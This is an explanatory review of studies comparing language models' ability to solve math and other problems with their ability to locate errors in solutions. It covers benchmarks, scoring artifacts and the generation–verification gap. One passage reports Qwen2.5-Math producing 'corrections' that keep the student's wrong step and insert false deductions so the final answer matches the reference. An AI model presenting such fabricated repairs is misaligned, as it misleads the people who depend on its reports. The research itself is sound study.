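Llama-3.1-405B solved 92.2% of the grade-school problems but located only 49.9% of the errors without help, a score of 39% after correcting for chance. It solved 69.8% of the competition problems, where its corrected score for locating errors was 16%. Models were only slightly more likely to find the error in a solution if they had solved the problem themselves.

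Part of this lag comes from the format. The solver is told to write a step-by-step solution, while the critic is told to give only the step number, so five of these models could have done better if they had been allowed to reason first. It's hard to say how much better. GPT-4o located 54.4% of the errors in the MATH part of ProcessBench, where it could reason, but those solutions are only half as long. The difference in format doesn't affect the comparison between the first two conditions, since the critic answers with only a number in both.

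Even with the reference solution, Llama-3.1-405B got more than a third of the grade-school errors wrong. A critic with the reference doesn't need to solve the problem, so if failed attempts at solving were the main reason for missed errors, the reference should have removed most of them.

The student's solution is hard to compare with the reference solution because their steps don't line up, as with the two ways of finding the cyclist's average speed. In the paper's example, about counting the kitchens in a space station, the student takes six steps and the reference takes three. The student introduces an unknown x that the reference doesn't use, and no intermediate quantity matches until the student's fourth step. A corrected version keeps the student's x and steps, so the first place it differs from the student's solution is much more likely to be the error.

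Two further results support this explanation. The researchers scored how much of the reference's content matched the student's work up to the error, and the corrected versions matched more closely (95–96% on the grade-school set, against 90% for the references). They also trained a classifier to predict which errors a critic would find. This match score was the most informative feature, ahead of the error's position and type. Neither result proves that alignment is the cause. The third condition is also the only one in which the model writes anything before it names a step, and to write a good correction it already has to work out what to change. Some of the benefit may come from that work, in which case it would appear with any prompt that allowed it.

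The critics' wrong answers were often close to the real error. On the grade-school set, 45% to 60% of them were within one step of it in most conditions, compared with 32% for random choices. If the student had misunderstood the question, models tended to name a step well after the misunderstanding, perhaps because each line follows sensibly from the one before until the result looks odd. If the student had left out a quantity or added an extra one, models tended to name a step slightly too early.

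### A strong solver that help makes worse

Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 87.3% of the competition problems, more than any other model in the experiment. On the grade-school set, it located 45.0% of the errors without help, 30.4% with the reference solution and 19.1% with its own corrected version, which is about as good as choosing at random.

The researchers read the model's corrections to find out why. The model often left the student's wrong step in place and added false deductions further down, so that the final answer matched the reference. In the example they print, the "corrected" solution gives several contradictory values for x. The model had solved the same problem correctly on its own, including the step it failed to repair.

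Suppose a model corrects the cyclist solution by keeping the average speed of 12.5 km/h in step 3 and writing in step 4 that 75 ÷ 12.5 is 6.25, which gives the right answer of 6 hours and 15 minutes. A critic that compares this version with the original finds the first difference at step 4 and blames that step, although its original arithmetic was correct. A bad correction like this is worse than none because it directs the critic to the wrong step.

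Manual checks fit this account. In a sample of 15 corrections from each model, about 70% of Qwen's were correct, compared with at least 93% for the other five. But the account can't be complete, because Qwen's score had already dropped by 15 points when it saw the reference solution and wrote no correction. It may have reverted to solving the problem when it saw a worked solution, as Zeng and colleagues had observed in other mathematics models. The pattern also doesn't extend to the competition problems, where Qwen's score rose from 21.9% to 28.5% with the reference solution and fell back to 21.5% with the corrected version. The safest conclusion is that training a model to reach right answers does not by itself make it good at locating errors in someone else's solution, and that this model is an extreme case.

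### Outside school mathematics

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) collects flawed and correct solutions in medicine, law, university-level science and mathematics, programming, and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Experts checked each solution or described what was wrong with it. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to give a verdict and identify the error. The study can show whether models that give a correct verdict also find the actual error in fields other than mathematics. It can't show whether models miss errors in solutions to problems they can solve, because they did not have to answer the original questions.

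Models that judge solutions with similar accuracy can differ in how well they identify the errors. On hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as accurate as those of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was much worse at identifying errors. On Lojban, the models' verdicts were also similar, but o3-mini was clearly better than GPT-4o at identifying errors. In law, the Claude models were best at this and o3-mini did relatively poorly. Skill at identifying errors seems to depend on the field as well as the model.

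Human experts had trouble too, which makes the models' failures less surprising. A clinician who judged answers to difficult medical questions was right in 57.7% of cases and identified the recorded error in 34.4%. Almost all the models did better on both measures. The team had picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. Lojban was the only field in which every model fell well short of the experts, who identified 86.7% of the errors.

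In another test, similar to the experiment with reference solutions, Recchia and colleagues gave a model both a correct and a flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the experts in 92.6% of cases on a set of mostly mathematical problems and in 73.8% on the science questions, better than critics that saw only the flawed solution. The first figure is far higher than any in the grade-school experiment. This may again be because the steps match, since the flawed solutions in the mathematical set are altered copies of the correct ones. On the science questions, the flawed solution argues for a different answer, and experts had revised most of the flawed solutions to hide the error better.

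The hardest cases were in programming. Some arguments about a program reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, for example by correctly calling the program faulty but describing a bug that it doesn't have. Both models and people often missed the flaws in these arguments, and even the human baseline matched the recorded error only 26.4% of the time. The difficulty is the same as when wrong steps lead to a right answer.

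### How large the lag is now

Reasoning models now show little gap between solving grade-school problems and finding errors in solutions to them. In 2024, o1-mini already located 88.9% of the errors in the grade-school part of ProcessBench and accepted 97.9% of the correct solutions. It remains unclear how large the gap is on problems near the limit of what models can solve.

*Hard2Verify* was built for that purpose, with problems from recent mathematical olympiads and solutions by some of the strongest models of 2025. Every step has a label, and the rule is strict: *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier one. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, ran newer critics on its 200 solutions. They used the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that a critic flags and the share of correct steps that it leaves alone:

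| Critic | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 69.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step as wrong (81.7% of the time), but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Some of those misses may be due to the strict rule. Wang and colleagues asked for a list of defects and the steps they occur in, and a critic that names the original mistake but not the steps that depend on it loses credit for each of those steps. With the original, simpler prompt, GPT-5 scored 85.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, so progress between versions is also hard to see.

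Wang and colleagues did not report how well these models solve the same problems, so their scores give only an upper limit on the lag. Coin flips would score 50 on this scale, so correcting for chance gives GPT-5.4 a score of 68 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 39. If both models could solve every problem, the lag would be 32 points for GPT-5.4 and 61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The actual lag is smaller to the extent that they fail to solve these problems, and newer models may have reduced it further. For comparison, the corrected difference for Llama-3.1-405B was 53 points, on grade-school problems and with a critic that had no room to reason.

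It is uncertain whether the best models still lag at this level. In *Hard2Verify*, the three models that judged their own steps did better at judging than at solving, though random guessing also scores higher on judging.

Models can find many of the errors that they miss in a single critique. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b critique each solution separately and then agree on a list of defects. On its own, this open model scores below the Claude and Gemini models, but the group beat them by up to 12 points. Combining critics helped mainly by catching more of the wrong steps, which suggests that one reading often finds an error that another missed. Similarly, QwQ did far better on ProcessBench with eight attempts than with one.

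Telling a solver where an error is still helps, as it did for PaLM 2, and adding an explanation helps more. Another open model, Nemotron 3 Super, retried 877 competition solutions in which the group had found a defect. It reached the right answer in 71.2% of the retries when it was told only which steps were faulty, and in 76.2% when it was also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

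## When models judge solutions better than they produce them

The opposite mismatch, in which a model fails to solve a problem but correctly judges a solution to it, is harder to demonstrate because a critic that accepts everything is right about every correct solution. In the main studies, a model therefore writes several answers to the same problem, judges them, and keeps the ones it rates highest. If those are right more often than the average answer, judging improves on solving alone.

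### Generating, judging and critiquing on one scale

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI compared three roles for a language model. The generator writes an answer, the discriminator gives only a probability that an answer contains a flaw, and the critic describes a flaw in words. They trained one model on examples of all three roles, so it could use what it learned as a generator when judging answers.

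The team scored every role by the quality of the answers it leads to. The generator's score is the average quality of a single answer. For the discriminator, the model writes two answers and keeps the one the discriminator prefers. For the critic, the model writes a critique of each answer, and a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The team then keeps the answer with the less serious flaw. On tasks with definite answers, a program replaces the person.

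Suppose a generator answers each question twice, its attempts are independent and each is right 40% of the time. Both answers are right in 16% of pairs, and exactly one is right in 48%. A judge that picks one answer from each pair at random scores 40%, the same as the generator, and a perfect judge scores 64%. A judge that chooses correctly in three quarters of the mixed pairs scores 52%. These scores are all on one scale, which avoids the different chance levels that make solving and critiquing hard to compare. Because both answers are to the same question, a judge gains nothing by only recognizing which questions are hard.

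The main task was to summarize what a text says about a given topic. The others were adding two six-digit numbers, sorting words alphabetically, answering reading comprehension questions from a test called RACE, and solving 3-SAT problems. In a 3-SAT problem, the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition has a form like "a is true, or f is false, or e is true".

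Judging answers, with either the discriminator or the critic, worked better than generating them, except on tasks the models could not do at all. The discriminator chose better answers than the critic on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse ones on addition and RACE. On summaries, the discriminator's lead stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

Saunders and colleagues take the discriminator's lead as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. Researchers have since tested this possibility by looking at models' activations. Saunders and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, which could account for the result on summaries but not the one on 3-SAT. The discriminator may recognize a particular human writer's style and predict flaws because that writer's summaries tend to have them, without identifying what the flaws are.

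The critic's lead on the other tasks may come from having its critiques checked. For example, suppose a critic compares two sets of answers to the same two reading questions, each with four options. One set is entirely correct and the other has one wrong answer. If the critic picks a question at random and proposes a different option at random, it finds the right correction to the flawed set one time in six. The checking program rejects every objection to the correct set. The critic therefore chooses the correct set through a lucky correction in 1/6 of cases and by chance in half of the remaining 5/6, or 58% of the time in total. A discriminator that guesses at random chooses the correct set 50% of the time.

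Saunders and colleagues suspect that this is why the critic did better, but they did not test it. Writing out a critique might also help a model judge, as a chain of thought does. In a separate experiment, they removed the human check and had the model rate its own critiques to tell an honest summary from a deliberately misleading one. Even when the model wrote many critiques and used the one it rated highest, it did worse than the discriminator.

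### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the comparison into a general measure. Let f be the solver, g the critic, and J the average correctness of a set of answers. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers, weighted by g's judgments) − J(f's answers)

In the simplest case, accepted answers have weight 1 and rejected ones have weight 0, so the gap is essentially the same as verifier gain. Song and colleagues give an example in which someone earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. A model writes five answers, of which three give the correct $10. The critic accepts three answers, of which two are correct. Accuracy is 60% across all five answers and 66.7% across the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The term *generation–verification gap* usually refers to the case where the same model writes and judges the answers.

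A solver that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 ÷ 40, or about 17%.

The models had been trained only to predict text, without any later tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. On two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, the relative gap rose steadily and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to train the model. This held when the model gave reasons before scoring an answer, but not for every way of asking for a judgment. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models mostly gained nothing from their own judgments, even though they solved some of the problems.

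On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, however, four Qwen2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and none gained as much as one percentage point by judging its own answers. Song and colleagues expected this, since a model that doesn't know a fact has no other way to check it.

The second task was Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, where checking should be easy. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, nearly tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%. The three smaller models gained nothing, partly because they rarely solved a puzzle and so had few correct answers to keep. But the 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy was 2.1%, could still have gained up to about 2.5 points from a critic that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Its actual gap was −0.07. Song and colleagues suggest that models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in training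 but hardly any checked Sudoku.

The result on facts doesn't hold in general. *The Future of Facts* trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them, and the gap usually closed with more training. Models also recognize real facts better than they recall them when few texts mention those facts. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which together give 68% after correcting for chance.

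The two studies probably differ because of where the answers come from. Song and colleagues filtered answers that the model had generated itself. If a model would identify the right score but never generates it, filtering can't help.

### Choosing the best of one's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had each of 14 models write several answers to a question, then choose the best from the full set. They measured the effect of choosing as the difference between the chosen answer's score and that of a randomly picked one. The tests covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions.

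When models chose among their own answers, they did better than random selection by a statistically significant margin in only two cases, both on trivia and by about two or three points. On GSM8K, their choices scored an average of 0.8 points below random selection. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating one. Adding more worked examples to the prompt helped slightly but did not change the overall result.

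At first sight this contradicts the steady growth that Song and colleagues found. But the two teams tested some of the same models on GSM8K, and their figures are close:

| Model | Gain from filtering (Song and colleagues) | Gain from choosing (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.4 points | 2.2 points |

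In both columns the gain is about zero for the smallest model and a few points for the largest. Song and colleagues had 128 answers per problem, so they could measure small gains more precisely. Jiang and colleagues started from the assumption that choosing is no better and tested whether the data contradicted it. A gain of 2.2 points was not enough to reject that assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is true. Their strongest models also had little to gain. GPT-4-Turbo solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems, and choosing raised that to 94.3%.

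The difficulty seems to be that a model's own wrong answers tend to look plausible to it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced them with obviously wrong ones, for example by multiplying or dividing a wrong number by 100, the models were much better at choosing the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which learned largely by restoring missing pieces of text, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. On the trivia and misconception questions, choosing improved the two models' scores by 4 to 6 points, more than for almost any other model. This fits the idea that next-word prediction trains a model to generate rather than to judge. But the two models also differ from the others in their training data, as the researchers point out, and they gained only about one point on GSM8K, so the finding is little evidence about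 mathematics.

Earlier work had reported that models can improve their writing by critiquing and revising it. Jiang and colleagues repeated some of those experiments and found that the scores could rise without the critique having any effect. In one task, where the model has to write a sentence containing certain keywords, it kept making the sentence longer, often ignoring the feedback, and the score still went up. When asked to compare revised versions with earlier ones, the models preferred the revision in only 47% to 59% of cases, depending on the task. Jiang and colleagues accept that a model can still usefully rank its best answer above its worst, as some training methods require, because that is easier than finding the best one.

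Models that check their work while solving leave fewer errors for a second check to find, which can also explain small gains. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They then searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small generation–verification gap can therefore mean that a model judges poorly, that it misses the same errors it made while solving, or that it already checked its work before answering.

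### Which problems favor the critic

Suppose the task is to choose some of the numbers 17, 24, 29, 38, 45 and 53, using each at most once, so that they add up to 100. Someone proposes 17, 38 and 45. Checking this takes one line: 17 + 38 + 45 = 100.

Finding the answer takes a search. The two largest numbers add up to only 98 and the four smallest already add up to 108, so the answer must contain exactly three numbers. That leaves 20 combinations, and only one works. With 40 numbers, there would be about a trillion combinations, but checking a proposed one would still take a single sum.

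Now suppose the task is to add all six numbers, and someone answers 196. The solver computes 17 + 24 = 41, 41 + 29 = 70, 70 + 38 = 108, 108 + 45 = 153 and 153 + 53 = 206. A critic checking 196 has to do the same five additions. A shortcut may catch some errors. Four of the numbers are odd, so the total must be even, which rules out 207 but not 196.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of searching needed to find an answer. Anyone who can check an answer can also find one by proposing candidates and testing each, so a critic can solve the first task with at most 20 checks. In the second task, there is nothing to search for. If the critic's judgment is only approximate, testing candidates improves the odds of a good answer but doesn't guarantee one.

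How hard a solution is to check also depends on what it claims. If it correctly claims that no selection adds up to 101, no single line can prove it, so the critic has to go through the same combinations as the solver.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across nine test sets, with critics improving results more on Sudoku, 3-SAT and the two mathematics sets than on matrix multiplication or questions that depend on knowledge of science, society or everyday life. Their explanation is that judging a factual answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, whereas solutions to Sudoku and 3-SAT are quick to check but slow to find. No known algorithm solves all large Sudoku and 3-SAT problems quickly, although nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible.

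There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although they write that there isn't. To test whether A × B = C, one can multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C rarely passes several such tests. But a critic benefits only if it uses this method and carries it out correctly. A problem that is easier to check than to solve in theory may not be easier for a particular model to check, as the smaller models' failure on Sudoku also suggests.

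Most math word problems lie between the two number tasks. The critic has to redo the arithmetic but doesn't have to find the approach.

### Where checking each step is not enough

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* gives a mathematical argument that checking a solution is easier than finding one. It represents a solution as a path of deductions, where every intermediate result is a point and every valid inference is an arrow from one point to another. A critic can check all the arrows in a proposed path at once, because whether one arrow exists doesn't depend on the others. A neural network with a fixed number of layers can do this in a single pass. Finding a path is harder because the right arrow to take now depends on where later arrows lead. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no such network can find a path in a single pass for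 problems of every size.

The argument has two limits. First, a solver that writes a chain of thought runs its network again for every word, so it isn't restricted to a single pass. Second, the argument assumes that the critic already knows which arrows exist, but in the cyclist's solution the difficulty is seeing that step 3 is not a valid inference.

A critic that judges every calculation perfectly can still approve a wrong solution if the solution leaves out a case. Suppose someone tries to show that no three of the six numbers above add up to 100. They list 19 combinations, add each one up correctly, and conclude that none of them makes 100, but they have left out 17, 38 and 45, which do. The final inference is arguably invalid, but to see this the critic has to work out that there should be 20 combinations, which it can't learn from checking the listed sums.

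The solver may also have misread the problem. A solver who overlooks the condition that each number may appear only once could answer 24 + 38 + 38 = 100. The addition is correct, so the critic can find the mistake only by comparing the answer with the problem.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes an automatic checker that would have this weakness. The checker picks out equations while a model is writing its solution and tests each one in about 25 milliseconds, without another language model. According to the paper, a solution can pass such checks and still answer the wrong question, use a flawed strategy or rest on false premises. The checks can also reject correct lines that depend on the problem's assumptions. For example, x² = 2x is false for most values of x but true in a problem where x is 2.

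*Grading the Graders* (2026) reports similar failures in a system that splits a model's reasoning into parts for a critic to check. The critic judged all 42 of its test cases correctly, but the system still let errors through, sometimes because the model being examined had given the critic the wrong subproblems and sometimes because the critic never saw the final answer. To catch such errors, a critic has to read the original problem and work out what a solution must contain, which is part of the solver's job.

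## Whether skill at solving predicts skill at critiquing

The claim that good solvers make good critics can mean that models with higher solving scores also have higher critiquing scores, or that any one model critiques better on the problems it can solve. Either can be true without the other. Suppose two models each try to solve 100 problems and judge one solution to each. Model A solves 80 and judges 70 solutions correctly, while model B solves 40 and judges 50 correctly, so the better solver is also the better critic. But if A judges correctly on 56 of the 80 problems it solves and 14 of the 20 it doesn't, its accuracy is 70% whether or not it can solve the problem.

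### Comparing models

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 15 sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, programming and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. The models answered the questions and also judged about 3,800 answers by eight models. The paper concludes that solving and critiquing improve together, roughly linearly. For the 15 general-purpose models, the correlation between the two scores works out at about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It falls to 0.67 without GPT-4, which scored far above the others on both.

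Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, is the clearest exception. It answered 45% of the questions correctly, slightly more than Vicuna-33B, but scored only 26 as a critic, compared with 52 for Vicuna and 51 for random verdicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training, which relied heavily on textbooks and exercises, did little to improve its critiquing.

Their critiquing score also favours models that reject many answers. It is the F1 score for spotting wrong answers, and 51.6% of the answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would score 68. When models were given worked examples, only GPT-4 scored higher than that. Some models' scores may therefore depend more on how often they reject answers than on how well they judge them, and the rejection rate can change with the prompt. Vicuna-13B rejected 22% of the answers when it gave only a verdict, and 5% when it analysed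 each answer first.

Zhou and colleagues scored critics by balanced accuracy, which gives 50% to a critic that accepts everything or rejects everything. Their 15 models acted as solvers and critics on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, with 64 attempts at solving each problem. Better solvers were again better critics. The strength of this correlation depended on the difficulty of the problems, which the team measured by the share of all the models' attempts that succeeded.

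On problems of medium difficulty, where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, critiquing skill rose almost linearly with solving skill, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, the relation levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as critics. On the easiest problems, solving scores were too close to the maximum to predict critiquing skill. Qwen2.5-7B and the much stronger Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how well a critic spots subtle mistakes by strong solvers, which a solving test doesn't measure. The exact shape of the relation at each difficulty level is uncertain because it is based on only 15 models.

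A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, because the answers differ. It accepts about half of the flawed solutions, because there are only two wrong options for the critic and the solver to pick from. Its balanced accuracy is then (0 + 50) ÷ 2 = 25%. With ten options, it would accept only one flawed solution in nine, and its balanced accuracy would be 44%. Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were not better critics on their hardest text problems, some of which have three options. They give this explanation for scores below 50% on those problems.

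### Judging solutions from the same family

Lu and colleagues separated solutions by origin, whereas the studies so far averaged over solutions from many models. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and compared solving with critiquing for the 21 models that had received further training after learning to predict text. Each of the 21 judged its own solutions, solutions by other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and solutions from other families.

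Models that were better at solving problems gave more accurate verdicts in all three cases. But they also accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions that they or other models in the same family had written. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong solutions from other families.

A model that solves more problems can judge its own solutions more accurately overall while accepting a larger share of the wrong ones, because it has fewer wrong solutions to misjudge. Suppose one model solves half of its problems and, as a critic, accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 75% of the time. A second model solves 90% of its problems and accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 70% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 88.5% of the time.

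Lu and colleagues conclude that models favor solutions that resemble their own. They converted the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning, and used these to measure how similar each pair of models was. Critics accepted more incorrect solutions from solvers that were more similar to them, both within and between model families. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the critic assigns to the solver's text, supported the same conclusion.

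However, false acceptance could rise without favoritism. When a model judges its own work, a better critic also faces a better solver's mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues found that critics in general have trouble with those. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only accepted solutions, also has less room to grow when the solver is already accurate. These problems are smaller between families, where strong and weak critics judge nearly the same solutions, so the results between families are better evidence that good solvers are good critics. Isolating favoritism would require giving the same wrong solutions to critics of similar ability inside and outside the solver's family.

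Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training widened the gap between how well Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models check their own solutions and how well they check those of other model families. The training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families, especially Qwen3, also became more useful as critics of other families, but they gained less from checking themselves. They rejected fewer correct solutions of their own but accepted more wrong ones.

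Lu and colleagues again suggest that models with this training already check their work while solving. The remaining errors are the ones those checks missed, and the same model is likely to miss them again. This would explain both the higher false acceptance and the smaller gain. The evidence is that phrases such as "wait" and "mistake" are far more common in Qwen3's solutions than in Llama 3's. But a model can write such phrases without catching any errors, and Qwen3 and Llama 3 also differ in many other ways.

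These results favor choosing a critic that is a strong solver and comes from a different family than the model whose work it will judge. A higher solving score is least informative about critiquing skill when the problems are very easy or very hard for all the candidates.

### Comparing the problems a model solves with those it doesn't

A user can't judge whether to trust a model's critique of a particular solution from the model's overall skill at solving problems. If models critique better on problems they can solve, a user could ask the model to solve the problem first and rely on its critique only if the answer is right. Two studies have tested whether models do critique better on those problems, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

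Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 800 solutions from ProcessBench, 400 to grade-school problems and 400 to harder problems from MATH. The models tried to solve each problem and, in a separate task, identified the first wrong step in the supplied solution or reported that there was none. Both models' critiques were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on the problems they had solved correctly.

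*LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports almost no link between whether a model solved a problem and whether it located the error in a student's work. The paper measures this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no results, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Across six models, two datasets and three conditions, phi ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, and the researchers consider anything below 0.2 weak. In their classifier for predicting which errors a critic would find, whether the model had solved the problem contributed 1.1%, compared with 17.9% for how closely the reference matched the student's work.

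Part of this conflict comes from the scales. Let p be the share of problems a model solves, q the share it critiques correctly, and d the difference in critiquing accuracy between solved and unsolved problems. Then

phi = d × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)))

If a model solves nearly everything, p(1 − p) is small, and even a large difference gives a small phi. The table shows the results from Zhang and colleagues on both scales:

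| Model and problems | Solved | Critiques right, solved problems | Critiques right, unsolved problems | Difference | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade school | 94.9% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 42 points | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, grade school | 97.4% | 50.2% | 16.1% | 34 points | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 29.8% | 61.5% | 23.0% | 38 points | 0.37 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 30.5% | 70.5% | 24.6% | 46 points | 0.43 |

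On grade-school problems, both values of phi fall in the range the other study calls weak. GPT-5's difference there is also based on only about 10 unsolved problems. Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times and pooled the results as if they were independent, so their margins of error are too narrow.

The two studies disagree on MATH problems. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, critics without a reference solution had phi values of 0.04 to 0.07 on these problems, which correspond to differences of about 3 to 7 points, far below the other study's 38. All 18 values for these problems were positive, including those for critics with help, so there may be a small link between solving and critiquing.

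### Errors under the wrong number

The critics in Zhang and colleagues' study almost never got credit for a flawed solution. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, got very different results from comparable models on the same data:

| Critic | Errors located, grade school | Correct solutions accepted, grade school | Errors located, MATH | Correct solutions accepted, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
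| GPT-4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.7% | 91.2% | 10.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.8% | 97.1% | 7.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o (Zheng and colleagues) | 70.0% | 91.2% | 54.4% | 76.6% |
| o1-mini (Zheng and colleagues) | 88.9% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 95.1% |

The two studies report similar rates for correct solutions, but the rates for flawed solutions are many times lower in the newer study. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 locates 5% of the errors in grade-school solutions when o1-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, locates 89%. Picking a step at random would locate about 20%, since the flawed solutions average about five steps.

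The most likely cause is a mismatch in step numbering. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, which may be why GPT-4 described the right mistake in the tangent problem but called it step 3 instead of step 2. If a critic numbers steps from 1, every error it locates correctly is scored as a miss. Its scores on correct solutions aren't affected, because it reports those with a separate code, −1. This would explain why the table shows low scores on flawed solutions and normal scores on correct ones.

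One example can't prove that the step numbers were off by one throughout. Critics that answered "no error" nearly every time would get similar scores. In the problem about Christina's good days, GPT-4's answer was step 5 and the label was step 2, which a shift of one doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues have released their data, so rescoring the answers with the numbers shifted by one could settle the question.

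Until then, their largest gaps between solving and critiquing deserve little weight. Each gap is the model's solving accuracy minus the harmonic mean of its two accuracies as a critic. On grade-school problems, the gap is 86.0 points for GPT-4 and 88.2 for GPT-5. GPT-4's gap would shrink to about 16 points if its harmonic mean were 79.2, like GPT-4o's, instead of 8.9, and even that would be a difference between two kinds of score.

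### How the mix of solutions can create a link

The low scores on flawed solutions also matter when comparing solved and unsolved problems. If a critic gets credit for its critiques of most correct solutions but hardly any flawed ones, its accuracy on a group of problems mainly reflects how many of that group's solutions are correct.

Suppose a critic is right about 90% of correct solutions and 5% of flawed ones, whether or not it can solve the problem. The problems it can solve are mostly easy, so other models tend to solve them too, and 65% of the supplied solutions to them are correct. For the problems it can't solve, only 25% are. Its accuracy is then

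solved problems: 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 5% = 60%

unsolved problems: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 5% = 26%

The difference is 34 points, as large as GPT-5's on grade-school problems, even though solving a problem doesn't help this critic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a problem's difficulty may affect both results, but they don't compare solved and unsolved problems separately for correct and flawed solutions.

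By their figures, the mix of correct and incorrect solutions could explain everything only if 82% of the solutions supplied to GPT-4 for the MATH problems it solved were correct, against 21% for those it did not solve. For GPT-5, the shares would have to be 79% and 22%. Difficulty alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference, because whether a supplied solution is correct also depends on which of several quite different models wrote it.

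The solving scores on MATH are also suspicious. GPT-4 and GPT-5 supposedly solved only 30% of these problems, while GPT-4o solved 76% of the MATH problems in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. Overly strict matching of fractions and formulas, or a faulty answer key, could explain such low scores. Zheng and colleagues' example record from ProcessBench has a label for whether the final answer is right but no reference answer, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain where they got their reference answers.

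If the reference answers came from the supplied solutions, a model would be counted as solving a problem only when its answer matched that of the solution it would later judge. The solved problems would then be almost entirely those whose supplied solution reaches the right answer. In the MATH part of ProcessBench, 81% of such solutions have no wrong step, close to the 82% and 79% needed. This is a conjecture, but it would explain both the low solving scores and the large differences.

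### Where solving a problem could help

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* avoids the problem of mixing correct and flawed solutions because all its solutions are flawed. Shared difficulty could still make the link between solving problems and locating errors look stronger than it is, but the link is weak anyway. The threshold of 0.2 exaggerates this weakness on grade-school problems, because Llama-3.1-405B solved so many of them that phi would have been only 0.29 even if the model had never located an error in a problem it couldn't solve. On the competition problems, the same model could have reached 0.37, but its phi was 0.04.

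The result covers only part of critiquing, however. The critics had to locate an error that they knew was there, and could not reason in writing before answering. Most importantly, they never saw a correct solution, and this may be where solving helps most. A critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the supplied one would behave like this:

| | Supplied solution is correct | Supplied solution is flawed |
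|---|---|---|
| Critic's own answer is right | Accepts it, correctly | Rejects it, correctly |
| Critic's own answer is wrong | Rejects it, wrongly | Usually rejects it, correctly |
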